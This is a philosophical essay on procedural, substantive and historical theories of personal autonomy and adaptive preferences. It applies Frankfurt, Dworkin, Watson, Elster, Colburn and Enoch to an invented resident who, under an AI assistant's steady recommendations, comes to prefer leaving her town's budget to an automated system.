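# Procedural and historical theories of autonomy and the preferences people form under AI influence

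## What makes a preference one's own

Philosophers use "personal autonomy" to mean governing oneself by desires and values that are one's own, with the mental capacities this requires. Immanuel Kant used "autonomy" more narrowly, to mean giving the moral law to oneself. Personal autonomy has no special tie to morality and can concern a career, a religion or a taste for cigarettes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the modern debate to the American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who in the 1970s wanted to know which of a person's decisions deserve protection from interference by others.

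Most of the difficulty is in defining "their own". People get their desires from parents, friends, schools and advertisements, and few would conclude that all those desires belong to somebody else. But if a hypnotist plants a desire in someone, it seems to be that person's own only in the sense that it is in their head.

### Freedom, competence and authenticity

John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom is the ability to act without obstacles and, on some views, with the necessary means. Autonomy concerns the desires and values that move a person to act. A prisoner who longs to go home lacks freedom, though the longing may be entirely the prisoner's own. If a hypnotist makes a man want to stay in an unlocked room, the man is free to leave, but his autonomy is compromised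 because the hypnotist produced his desire to stay.

A person can be autonomous in general but not in one respect. Christman's example is a smoker who manages the rest of their life well but cannot control their smoking. He also insists that ordinary autonomy, as opposed to some ideal of it, must be within reach of most adults, because responsibility and equal political standing, among other things, depend on it. A theory's test for autonomy is therefore probably too demanding if hardly anyone passes it.

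Theories of autonomy usually have two parts. The competence condition lists the capacities a person needs, such as reasoning, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. The authenticity condition specifies when a desire or value counts as the person's own. Someone with a high fever may be too ill to decide anything, yet still want exactly what they have always wanted. Someone else may reason faultlessly from values that another person instilled in them. A few philosophers, including Bernard Berofsky, require only competence, but most think the second example shows that competence is not enough.

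### Ana and the town budget

An accepted loss of influence occurs when a person has less say than before over their own life or public decisions, and either does not mind or prefers it. In an invented example, Ana used to speak at her town's budget meetings. For three years an AI assistant summarised the meetings for her and recommended leaving the decisions to an automated system. She now prefers this and feels no loss.

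Parts of Ana's story are already common. Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights* (2025) describes a growing number of cities that use AI to transcribe, caption and summarise public meetings. Such tools need not take away residents' say. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports that the city of Rochester Hills used a chatbot to answer questions about its 300-page budget and received hundreds of comments from residents within weeks. Ana's story adds the steady recommendation to hand the decisions over.

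Ana's contentment does not settle her case, because whatever produced her preference may have produced the contentment too. The hypnotised man, for example, is content in his room. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who approves of this without reservation. He thinks her approval may only show how deep the oppression goes. Even if he is wrong about her, feeling satisfied does not prove that the satisfaction has a sound source. Contentment also involves less than approval, since Ana may feel no loss either because she thought the matter over or because she has stopped thinking about it.

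The fact that a machine influenced Ana does not by itself show that her preference is not her own. If a neighbour who worked as an accountant had gone to the meetings, told her what happened and advised her to trust the system, that would also have been influence, and most people would call it advice. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), point out that everything a person does is a response to circumstances outside their control. A theory of autonomy, as they describe it, must distinguish the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely contribute to it.

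A preference may be a person's own even if a wrong helped to cause it. Enoch imagines someone who is kidnapped and held for years in a room with a piano and little else, and who comes out loving to play. Enoch does not think the kidnapping makes that love any less the person's own, even though it helped to cause it.

Some philosophers, known as incompatibilists, hold that people do not govern themselves at all if events beyond their control determine their motives. Even if they are right, their view is little help with Ana's case. If the causes of her preference stop it from being her own, then similar causes do the same to the preference of the neighbour who reads the whole budget and complains to the council every spring.

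The story leaves out several important facts. The summaries may have been fair, or they may have omitted every time a resident's speech changed a vote. The recommendation may have come with reasons Ana could check, or it may have just been repeated every month. She may not know how much it influenced her, and she may not be able to change her mind now. Theories of autonomy disagree about which of these facts matter.

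### Two ways of dividing the theories

One division among theories of autonomy is over whether they limit what a person can autonomously prefer. A procedural theory judges autonomy by how a preference came about or how the person assesses it, and sets no limit on its object, so a person could autonomously prefer the convent, the army or a life in service. On a substantive theory, some preferences or social positions rule out autonomy however they came about. Natalie Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, distinguishes strong and weak versions. Strong versions restrict content directly, so that nobody can autonomously want to be a slave. Weak versions do not restrict content directly but require an attitude with some moral weight, such as self-respect. Marina Oshana's theory instead requires that a person's circumstances give them actual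 power over the significant choices in their life, and slavery removes that power whatever the slave thinks of it.

Stoljar discusses a real example from the philosopher Uma Narayan, the Sufi Pirzadi women of one community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women say openly that these practices limit their education and movement and make them dependent on men, but they also value them as a sign of modesty and of their standing among other Muslim women. Narayan resists treating these women as dupes because she would count a normal adult's choice as autonomous unless someone literally coerced it. Oshana holds that constraints can be severe enough to undermine autonomy even when the person accepts them.

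The case for procedural theories rests largely on a worry about who decides which choices count as autonomous. If a restricted life can never be chosen autonomously, even freely and rationally, then "autonomous" just describes ways of life the theorist approves of. *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* (2024) reports that proceduralists fear such a theory would impose a conception of the good, dismiss women who embrace traditional roles, and provide a pretext for coercion. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) argues similarly against theories that make good social conditions part of what autonomy is. She argues that, where conditions are bad, these theories recommend actions that reinforce oppression. Substantive theorists answer that if a concept of autonomy counts people as governing themselves when they enter oppression, it no longer captures what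 anyone valued in autonomy.

Enoch does not try to be morally neutral, but still thinks that content is not what makes a preference one's own. Suppose someone wants something bad, and other people use unjust means to make them want something good. The new preference seems not to be fully the person's own, even though nothing is wrong with its content. Ana's case can be reversed in the same way. Suppose the assistant had spent three years influencing a resident who never cared about the budget, until that resident spoke at every meeting. Few would object to the result, but it would be just as unclear whether the preference was the resident's own.

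The other division is over whether a person's past matters to their autonomy. On a structural theory, autonomy depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together now. On a historical theory, two people with identical minds now can differ in autonomy because their pasts differ. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009), which calls structural theories "internalist", gives the case that usually motivates the historical side. Two people have the same beliefs, desires and abilities, but one acquired them by growing up in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against that person's will. Most people want to say that only the first has those attitudes autonomously, and nothing in their present minds could justify the difference.

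Structural theorists have two replies. Frankfurt denies the difference. He holds that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits with the rest of their mind, then "it really does not matter how he got that way". (Frankfurt was writing about moral responsibility, and Mele (2025) quotes the passage in *Moral Responsibility* as a statement of the view Mele opposes.) David Shoemaker looks for a present ability that the brainwashed twin must lack, and suggests that people cannot reflect critically on implanted attitudes. Weimer doubts that this has to be so. A brainwasher could leave the victim's powers of reflection alone and make the new values so central that the victim judges everything else by them. Slower influence might work the same way. If Ana absorbed from the summaries the idea that a budget is a purely technical matter, she would probably find the summaries sensible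 when she looked back at them.

A historical theory can set conditions on a person's present control over a preference as well as on how she formed it. Weimer borrows Alfred Mele's case of Alice, an addiction researcher who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She then decides the experiment is too dangerous but finds she cannot stop wanting the drug. She formed the desire autonomously, but she no longer controls whether she keeps it. How Ana's preference began is therefore a separate question from whether she controls it now.

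A theory can be procedural or substantive, and either kind can be structural or historical. Frankfurt's theory, on which a desire is one's own if one endorses it in the right way, is procedural and structural. Mele's is procedural and historical. Christman's is also procedural, but it is harder to classify as structural or historical because it depends on how a person would react now to learning how a trait came about. A flat ban on servile preferences is substantive and applies regardless of how they formed. Enoch's own view is historical but not neutral, because a preference falls short of autonomy when injustice towards the person shaped it, and applying that test requires deciding what counts as injustice.

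### Consent, paternalism and the two values

Consent changes what other people may do. Enoch quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who wrote that it turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". But a person who hands a wallet to an armed robber, however eagerly, gives up no right to it. Enoch holds that consent matters chiefly because autonomy does, since people need the power to consent in order to run their own lives. If injustice has shaped the preference behind the consent, the consent may lack its usual force. A town council that defended its automated system by pointing to residents like Ana would be relying on her preference being her own.

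It would also have to identify exactly what she agreed to. Someone who picks the best option from a poor set consents to that option over the others, but not to having such a poor set. For example, Ana may prefer the automated system to meetings where the council ignores every speaker without agreeing that the council may ignore them.

Paternalism is interference with a person against their will and for their own good. The standard objection is that it treats the person as unable to judge what is good for them. If Ana's preference is her own, that objection applies to taking away her assistant for her own good or pressing her to go back to the meetings. If it is not, Enoch thinks the objection weakens and may disappear. He adds that this is not a reason to interfere, and that other reasons against it remain, such as the downsides of interfering and the difficulty of knowing what shaped someone's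 wishes. Christman, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is more protective of people's choices. He argues that as long as an adult can still reflect and choose, overriding their choice shows them less respect than letting them make their own mistakes, even when outside pressures severely limit them.

Enoch distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter if they have the final say on it, and non-alienation if their own deep commitments determine how it turns out. (Christman uses "non-alienation" differently, for the absence of a certain feeling on reflection.) The two usually occur together, but not always. If a government imposes a policy that fits a citizen's principles perfectly but doesn't ask for their consent, it violates only their sovereignty.

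Ana is sovereign over her own evenings, and nobody made her stay at home. She only ever had a say in the town's budget, not the last word, so there she has given up a share of influence. It is much less clear whether her preference also shows non-alienation. Enoch's *How nudging upsets autonomy* (2024) adds the possibility that nudging, which steers people's choices without forbidding anything, can leave both values intact but break the connection between them, so that people live by their commitments, but not because the choice was theirs. Ana might have made the decision herself, and it might suit her values, but the fit might be due more to the assistant than to her.

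A thought experiment can stipulate everything about a person's mind and past. Each one below changes one or two things at a time to show which facts a given theory treats as decisive. Studies of AI influence seldom supply all of those facts. Comparing the theories with these studies shows where the evidence supports a verdict and where it lacks something a theory needs. Ana's case can then supply the missing details one by one. The first thought experiment, Frankfurt's, is about a drug addict who is glad to be one.

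## Frankfurt's willing addict and the test of endorsement

The willing addict comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*. Frankfurt was writing about free will and moral responsibility. Philosophers of autonomy borrowed his account because it offers a simple way to decide whether a desire is a person's own, which is to ask whether the person endorses it.

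### The three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as the desire to smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean whichever desire actually moves someone to act. Someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular first-order desire to be their will.

A second-order desire need not be a second-order volition, because a person can want to have a desire without wanting it to lead to action. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he can't.

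The three addicts have the same physical addiction, and none of them can resist it. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, but the desire for the drug always moves him instead. Both desires are his in that they occur in him, but by siding with the desire to refrain, he has made it "more truly his own". Frankfurt thinks this is why he can sensibly complain that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. Mele's Alice, who addicted herself to heroin as research and then could not stop wanting it, is in the same position.

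The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may feel the same conflict, and he can reason well about how to get his supply, but he doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons and thinks adults sometimes act wantonly. The wanton's will is not free either, though for a different reason. Frankfurt defines free will as the freedom to have the will one wants, and the wanton doesn't want any particular will.

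The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt holds that his will is not free, because he would take the drug whether or not he wanted to act on the craving. As Scanlon explains it, it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on. Yet Frankfurt also holds that the addict takes the drug freely and of his own free will, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because both his endorsement and his physiology support the desire. This second claim matters most for the authenticity condition, because the craving is the addict's own even though he could not get rid of it if he tried.

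In a footnote, Frankfurt considers the case in which somebody else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He concludes that both people may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, and compares them to two people who flick different switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would turn on the light. He does not suggest there that the other person's scheme makes the desire less the addict's own.

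Ana could resemble any of Frankfurt's three addicts. She might wish every month that her old interest in the meetings would outweigh the convenience of the summaries, and stay at home anyway. She might use the assistant expertly but never have considered whether she wants to be someone who leaves such things to a machine. Or she might have considered it and be glad to be that person, so that a returning urge to speak at a meeting would annoy her. Her contentment rules out the first case but doesn't show which of the other two she is in, and she has endorsed her preference only in the third.

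Frankfurt requires little of an endorsement, however. He allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake, and he puts no restriction on the grounds for them. Some people are kind when they want to be kind, without struggle or forethought. Ana could endorse her preference just as easily, without having examined the arguments for it.

### Wholeheartedness

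People can be divided about their second-order desires too. Frankfurt said in 1971 that someone with a severe conflict at that level may have no second-order volition, and may become a bystander to whatever moves them. His later work required people to be free of such conflict and to endorse the desire wholeheartedly, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as committing without reservation and seeing no reason to keep deliberating. Later still, he described this state as satisfaction. According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), a person is satisfied with an endorsing desire if they have no higher desire to be rid of it. On this definition, a person doesn't need an endless series of higher desires, each approving the one below it.

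Some critics think wholeheartedness is the wrong ideal. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that people of mixed race often inherit conflicting traditions and commitments, so ambivalence is an inescapable part of how they make decisions. Oshana makes a similar point about living in a racist society. Their cases suggest that doubt can be an accurate response to someone's situation. Requiring wholeheartedness also has the awkward implication that Ana's preference is less securely her own if three years of summaries left her with a few doubts than if they had removed every doubt.

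Frankfurt's view that it does not matter how a person came to be wholehearted goes back to his early work. In 1971 he saw no contradiction in the idea that forces beyond a person's control, or even someone else, could be responsible for that person's having free will. In 1988, in a passage that Mele quotes, he wrote that the causes of people's identifications are irrelevant to whether they act freely. Mele attacks this claim in his best-known reply, in which manipulators replace a woman's values overnight.

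### Dworkin's second condition

Gerald Dworkin shared Frankfurt's starting point but did not think endorsement was enough. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and the process of identifying meets certain procedural constraints. Samantha Vice's thesis *Personal Autonomy* (1999) sets out his two conditions in full. Authenticity requires that the person identify with their desires. Procedural independence requires that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it "in some way alien to the individual". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion, unacceptable social conditioning and psychological disturbance among the things Dworkin meant to exclude.

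The second condition makes the theory historical. An endorsement that a hypnotist produced fails it, however strongly the person now holds that endorsement. Vice points out that people can reflect on compelled attitudes and identify with them, just as they can with voluntary ones, so the difference may lie in how the person acquired the attitude or in what now sustains it. What sustains it could matter for Ana, who may have formed her preference from good evidence in the first month and may hold it in the third year only because the assistant recommends it so often.

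Procedural independence cannot mean freedom from all influence, since nobody would have it. Copp argues in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that upbringing makes children capable of autonomy in the first place, so not choosing their values does not undermine their autonomy. Vice therefore reads Dworkin's condition as a list of exclusions, but it is difficult to say what belongs on the list. Dworkin acknowledged that he needed a principled way to separate influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. An assistant presumably improves Ana's faculties by explaining the budget's figures clearly, and it subverts them by hiding half the figures. It is hard to say whether repeating a sincere recommendation thirty-six times improves or subverts them.

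In 1988 Dworkin changed the first condition. He now required only the capacity to reflect on one's desires and then accept or change them, because he thought brainwashing damages a person's ability to make or reject identifications, rather than any particular identification. Vice objects that someone could then have the necessary mental abilities, never use them, and still count as autonomous. Her objection is relevant to the version of Ana who has never considered the matter. She fails Frankfurt's test because she has no second-order volition, but she might pass Dworkin's revised test, provided the assistant has left her able to raise the question.

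### The regress of higher orders

Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's account in *Free Agency* (1975) on the grounds that a second-order volition is still just a desire. If a man's desire for the drug conflicts with his desire to refrain, a further desire that one of them should win seems only to add another desire to the conflict. He might not care whether that desire prevails, in which case he is a wanton about his second-order desires. Desires of any higher order would face the same problem.

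Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He conceded that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, but held that a person can end it by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. If someone wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly insist that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise. Frankfurt wrote that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson thought that ending the series this way amounted to arbitrarily refusing to go any further.

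According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later agreed that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". He tried again with an analogy to arithmetic, described in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Frankfurt II*. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the result, and then check the check, but no number of checks can rule out a mistake. Still, it is not arbitrary to stop once they are confident that more checking would give the same answer. Frankfurt thinks the same is true of deliberating about one's desires.

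This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it is less clear that it explains why the endorsement has authority. A sum has a correct answer whatever the person adding it up believes, so their confidence can at least be a sign that they got it right. On Frankfurt's theory, whether a desire is someone's own depends on the commitment itself, so there is no separate fact they could be right about. A resident whose only information came from slanted summaries might be just as sure that further thought would change nothing.

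*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two ways for a theory of this kind to end the regress. Structural versions, such as Frankfurt's, appeal to how the person's attitudes are arranged. Procedural versions, such as Dworkin's, appeal to the process that led to the endorsement. The procedural answer bases the endorsement's authority on something other than another desire, but it needs an account of which processes are good enough.

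### Watson's alternative

Watson's own solution drops the levels and looks at where a motive comes from. He distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees any reason to do it, not even a small one that larger ones outweigh.

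Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that they would set out, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. Combined with their factual beliefs, these values produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. He calls these values the person's valuational system, and whatever moves them to act their motivational system. People are free agents to the extent that their values can govern what they do. The unwilling addict is unfree because his craving moves him to take the drug even though he judges that he should refrain.

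Watson gives values this authority because people can reject one of their values only by appealing to others they still hold. Nobody can step back from all their values at once and still have a point of view from which to judge. He also thinks Frankfurt gets the order of deliberation wrong, because people usually first ask which course of action is most worth taking, and only then, if at all, want the corresponding desire to move them to act.

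Watson describes someone whose upbringing left them with an aversion to divorce that persists even though they see no justification for staying married. On this theory, the aversion is not one of their values, even if they still call divorce wicked and feel guilty at the thought of it. Ana's preference for leaving the budget to the system might be like this. If she had a quiet hour to think and could find nothing to say for it, it would be a habit she had picked up from the assistant, but if she argued for it sincerely, it would be part of her point of view.

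According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Watson later conceded that people can freely do something they do not value most. Someone who stays out with friends on a weeknight may think going home would be better and still fully identify with the desire to stay. So identifying with a desire seems to be different from judging its object best, and Frankfurt's idea of identification keeps some of its appeal.

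### Acknowledging a desire and approving of it

The term "identification" also needs explaining. Christman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two things it could mean, and both cause problems. Identifying with a desire might mean acknowledging that it is part of oneself, but the unwilling addict can acknowledge his craving, as can anyone with an imposed or constricting trait. It might instead mean approving of the desire, but people have plenty of traits that are thoroughly their own and that they don't fully approve of. A man who knows he is too competitive isn't governed by someone else just because he disapproves of that trait.

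Vice replies by looking for a middle position, using Berofsky's distinction between endorsing a motive and appropriating it. A person can regret having a motive and still accept it as part of who they are. A motive would undermine autonomy if it were so foreign to the person that it left them deeply divided. Frankfurt's notion of satisfaction is similar, since it requires the absence of active resistance rather than warm approval, and Christman's theory relies on the absence of alienation.

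With this reply, the theory no longer requires people to see themselves as perfect, but it also lowers the standard for counting a preference as a person's own. A resident might stop going to meetings, think it a pity, and come to accept that she is no longer the sort of person who goes. Her preference for staying at home is her own if identification means appropriation, but not if it means approval. Accepted loss of influence includes people who don't mind the loss as well as those who prefer it, so many actual cases may depend on which meaning a theorist chooses.

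### When one influence shapes both levels

A more damaging problem for endorsement is that whatever produced the desire may also have produced the approval. Christman attributes versions of this objection to Irving Thalberg and Marilyn Friedman, among others. An upbringing can teach a girl both to want a subordinate place and to be proud of wanting it, in which case her pride is poor evidence that the wish is her own. Thalberg also questioned why higher-level attitudes should have any priority, and Friedman thought hierarchical theorists were assuming an uncaused "true self" at the top of the hierarchy.

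Friedman's remedy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to her *Autonomy and the split-level self* (1986), is to integrate desires of different orders instead of arranging them in a hierarchy. An attraction of this approach is that lower-order desires could correct higher-order ones, as well as the reverse. A moment of resentment at being left out of a decision could count against a person's stated view that she is happy to be left out. But integration does not obviously solve the problem, because a thorough enough influence could remove the resentment too.

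Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, concludes that desires of any higher order cannot guarantee autonomy, since indoctrination could have produced those too. Watson made a similar point about Frankfurt in his introduction to the anthology. He asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to love their place in it, might not have effective second-order volitions. He added in a footnote that the point applied equally to his own *Free Agency*. Conditioning can instil values as well as desires, and a citizen who defends his caste in a cool moment expresses his values as Watson defines them.

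Frankfurt's defenders can fairly reply that the objection may also count against ordinary moral education. Parents who teach a child to be honest usually teach the child to approve of honesty as well. One influence has shaped both levels, yet hardly anyone concludes that the adult's honesty belongs to the parents. A common cause therefore can't be the problem by itself. Critics need to say how the girl's upbringing differs from the honest child's, and present attitudes may not reveal any difference. Dworkin and Hyun look for it in the past. Hyun, for example, requires that a person's values have a causal history free of coercion and manipulation. Frankfurt can instead accept that both preferences are their owners' own. That is consistent, but it means giving up the judgement about hypnosis and brainwashing that leads most people to want a theory of authenticity.

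### A smaller say, wholeheartedly accepted

Suppose Ana meets Frankfurt's conditions in full. She prefers to leave the budget to the automated system, wants that preference to guide what she does, has no reservations about it, and finds that it fits with everything else she cares about. On his theory the preference is her own, whether the summaries were fair or left out every speech that had changed a vote. If the company that sells the system had designed the assistant to produce this preference, the company might be fully responsible for the result, like the person who made the willing addict an addict, but the preference would still be Ana's. It would also be hers if she could no longer change her mind, since the willing addict can't change his. On Watson's theory, too, the preference is hers if she would defend the arrangement in a cool moment. Dworkin could object to the slanted summaries,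 but only because he requires more than endorsement.

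## The fox, the grapes and preferences that adjust to lost options

In a fable usually credited to Aesop, a fox wants some grapes, finds he cannot reach them, and decides they were sour anyway. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which change because some options became unavailable. He was partly interested in fairness. If somebody asks why the fox got no grapes, "he doesn't want any" is a poor answer, because he stopped wanting them only when he was convinced he wouldn't get them.

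A town council could give the same poor answer. In Ana's story, the meetings stayed open and she stopped going. Suppose instead that the council abolishes public comment and hands the budget to the automated system at the start, while Ana still wants to speak. She is annoyed for a few months, but her assistant keeps summarising the system's decisions and recommending the arrangement. After three years she says she wouldn't want to speak even if the council let her, and the council cites her as proof that residents lost nothing. If she endorses her new preference wholeheartedly, Frankfurt would count it as her own. Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences would also ask how losing the option changed what she wants.

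### Which preference has to change

Enoch argues that clear cases of adaptive preference are rarer than they seem, because people often don't specify which options a preference compares. He imagines a teenager who would rather be a composer than a philosopher, and a philosopher than a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose and takes up philosophy. If she only prefers philosophy to law, her preference hasn't adapted, because she already had it. It is adaptive only if she now prefers philosophy even to the composing career she would have had with more talent. Likewise, a fox who eats something duller but admits that the grapes looked sweet has kept his old preferences.

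An option can also gain drawbacks and remain available. A fox who learns that the climb is dangerous may sensibly leave the grapes alone and still like grapes. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, makes a similar point about a gay man in a deeply religious community. The man might prefer having a relationship with a woman and keeping his place in the community to having a relationship with a man and being expelled. His preference has adapted only if he comes to prefer relationships with women whatever happens to his place in the community.

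Getting used to a loss is also different from forming an adaptive preference. Enoch cites Peter Railton on people with permanent colostomies, who turn out to be happier than they had expected and happier than patients whose colostomies are temporary. They would still rather live without one, even though their feelings have adjusted. Some accepted losses of influence are probably like this. If Ana no longer minds the council's decision but would gladly take back her three minutes at the microphone, she has no adaptive preference for the council to cite. A survey that asked residents only whether they were satisfied would not show whether they still wanted what they had lost.

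Enoch counts the fox's preference as adaptive even though it rests on a false belief. The fox believes that the grapes are sour because he couldn't have them, not because he had any evidence. Enoch is less sure about a low-paid Walmart employee who votes on the belief that he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity. Ana may have stopped wanting to speak because she falsely believed that no resident's comment had ever changed a vote. If she believed this because the assistant told her so, misinformation explains her preference better than adaptation does. If she believed it because it made the closure easier to bear, her preference is adaptive, like the fox's.

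### Unnoticed adjustment and deliberate planning

Elster reserved the term "adaptive preference" for changes produced by a purely causal process that the person doesn't notice, as in the fox's case. He contrasted this process with character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their own desires, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might train himself to stop craving what he can't have. The fox and the Stoic may both end up with no desire for grapes, but Elster thought that the fox's unnoticed adjustment undermines autonomy, while character planning need not.

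Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with that verdict but thinks Elster fails to explain it. One explanation would be that the fox's preference has causes outside his control. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, objects that this is true of harmless preferences too. Hearing Handel makes people want to hear more, through sound waves and nerves, and nobody thinks that taste is suspect. If only uncaused preferences counted as autonomous, nobody would have any autonomous preferences unless determinism were false.

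The other possible explanation is that the Stoic acts on a higher-order desire, a desire about his desires, while the fox does not. Drawing on objections that Watson, Thalberg and Friedman made to Frankfurt, Colburn replies that a higher-order desire also has a source, and that the pressure that changed the original desire may have produced it too. The fox may also have a higher-order desire. Enoch notes that a fox who still wants the grapes may already wish that he didn't, and that this wish may help change what he wants.

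People can also plan deliberately in response to dreadful circumstances. Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's worry about self-abnegation, in which people whose options have shrunk drastically set out to eliminate the desires that now make them unhappy. They know what they are doing, so on Elster's account they seem to be planning their characters. In the week the council abolished public comment, Ana might have resolved to train herself to stop caring about the budget. She would have been aware of the whole process, but that alone doesn't seem to make her case much better than the fox's.

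### Covert influence

Colburn proposes that adaptation undermines autonomy because it involves covert influence, which is an explanation of a person's preference that the person is necessarily unaware of. People don't know most of the causes of their tastes, but they could usually learn them and keep the tastes. A Handel lover, for example, can find out that the taste began with a radio in the kitchen and still love Handel. But if the fox realised that he thinks the grapes sour merely because they are out of reach, he could hardly go on thinking them sour for that reason.

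This gives Colburn the distinction he thinks Elster needed. A person who decides to reshape a desire knows about the decision, so character planning is never covert in the sense that matters, although the means may be covert. Someone who has failed to change by willpower could hire an expert in covert techniques, and Colburn allows that this still counts as planning because the person made the crucial decision openly.

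In 2011 Colburn held that autonomy requires the absence of covert influence, but left open whether that was enough. By 2015 he held that preferences are authentic if and only if they have no covert explanation. He used "authentic" in a special sense, to mean that satisfying the preference contributes to the person's life going well. Colburn wants a view that takes people's own perspectives seriously without taking every preference at face value. His example is a woman who responds to endemic sexism at work by lowering her ambitions. She no longer wants to run the company and sincerely prefers a less powerful job. He thinks we can still ask whether her life would have gone better with her old ambition, even if interfering now would only make things worse.

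Colburn also considers whether the trouble with hypnosis is that the preference comes from another person. He rejects this explanation. If a friend lends someone a CD hoping to get them hooked on Handel, and it works, nothing is wrong with the resulting taste. And a problematic preference, such as an addiction, can develop without anyone else's involvement. So even if a company designed Ana's assistant to recommend the automated system, that alone wouldn't show, on Colburn's view, that her preference lacks autonomy. If she can see the recommendation and the reasons given for it, there may be no covert influence.

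Whether her preference has a covert explanation depends on whether that explanation could still hold if she knew it. She might be able to say that the council closed the meetings, so she found other things to do on Tuesday evenings, and now she likes those better. That explanation doesn't require her to be unaware of it. But if she believes that public comment was always a waste of time, and believes it only because she can't take part, she is in the fox's position. The same test applies to the monthly recommendations. If their arguments persuaded her, she can know that and stay persuaded, but if they worked only through familiarity, and would stop working once she noticed, their influence was covert. The test does not depend on whether the council had any right to close the meetings.

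Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Some of them do seem harmless. A man may love a stretch of coast because, without his knowing it, it reminds him of a childhood holiday, and the charm might vanish if someone pointed this out. It seems harsh to say that he has no authentic wish to walk there. Colburn could accept this result, since he warns that even the best theory of authenticity will have some counterintuitive implications. But the example suggests that an influence's dependence on going unnoticed may indicate a problem without being the problem itself.

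### Why adjusting is often sensible

Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) had already defended adaptation more generally, arguing that many of the preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Everyone faces limited options, and someone who keeps longing for things they can't have wastes effort and is likely to be miserable. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal of the preference to separate the good cases from the bad.

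Enoch agrees that adapting is often a very good idea, and adds that it can be an important means of survival for people living under oppression. But he thinks adaptive preferences are odd because of the reasons behind them. A person's reasons for preferring philosophy to music are normally about philosophy and music. The would-be composer changes her mind because continuing to want a career in music would make her unhappy, which is a reason about the wanting rather than the career. Enoch compares this to accepting money to believe that the number of stars in the universe is even. The money may make the belief worth having, but it is not evidence that the belief is true. He therefore thinks many adaptive preferences are irrational in one respect, though perhaps not overall. He denies that this makes them any less autonomous.

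Bruckner's test, like Frankfurt's, raises the question of how much an appraisal has to involve. People can approve, on reflection, of inconsistent preferences. But if the appraisal required full information about every alternative, hardly anyone would pass. A moderate version would require that Ana has thought about her preference and considers it worth acting on. She may well meet this requirement. After three years of the same advice, though, her standards for judging the preference may have adapted along with it.

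Dale Dorsey argues more broadly that if the standard examples are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are troubling. On this view, the fact that Ana's preference adjusted to a lost option doesn't count for or against her autonomy. If something is wrong, it must be something else, such as what she now prefers, what she believes, or how she lost the option.

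### The self-starving woman

Enoch's example of the woman who goes hungry so that her husband can overeat goes back to Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Her family has enough food for everyone, but her society heavily penalizes women who don't make the sacrifice.

Khader does not think the main problem is a lack of autonomy. On her account, a preference is adaptive if it is incompatible with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that don't support flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. Hunger is clearly incompatible with basic flourishing, but losing a turn at a budget meeting probably isn't, so Ana's preference might not count as adaptive on Khader's account, however it formed.

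Enoch thinks the woman's autonomy is at stake, and he reaches his proposal largely by eliminating the alternatives. Her desires are in harmony, so he concludes that harmony isn't enough for autonomy. In Christman's theory, autonomy depends on how a person would react on reflection to the history of their own traits. Enoch rejects this too, because a thoroughly oppressed woman might react with approval.

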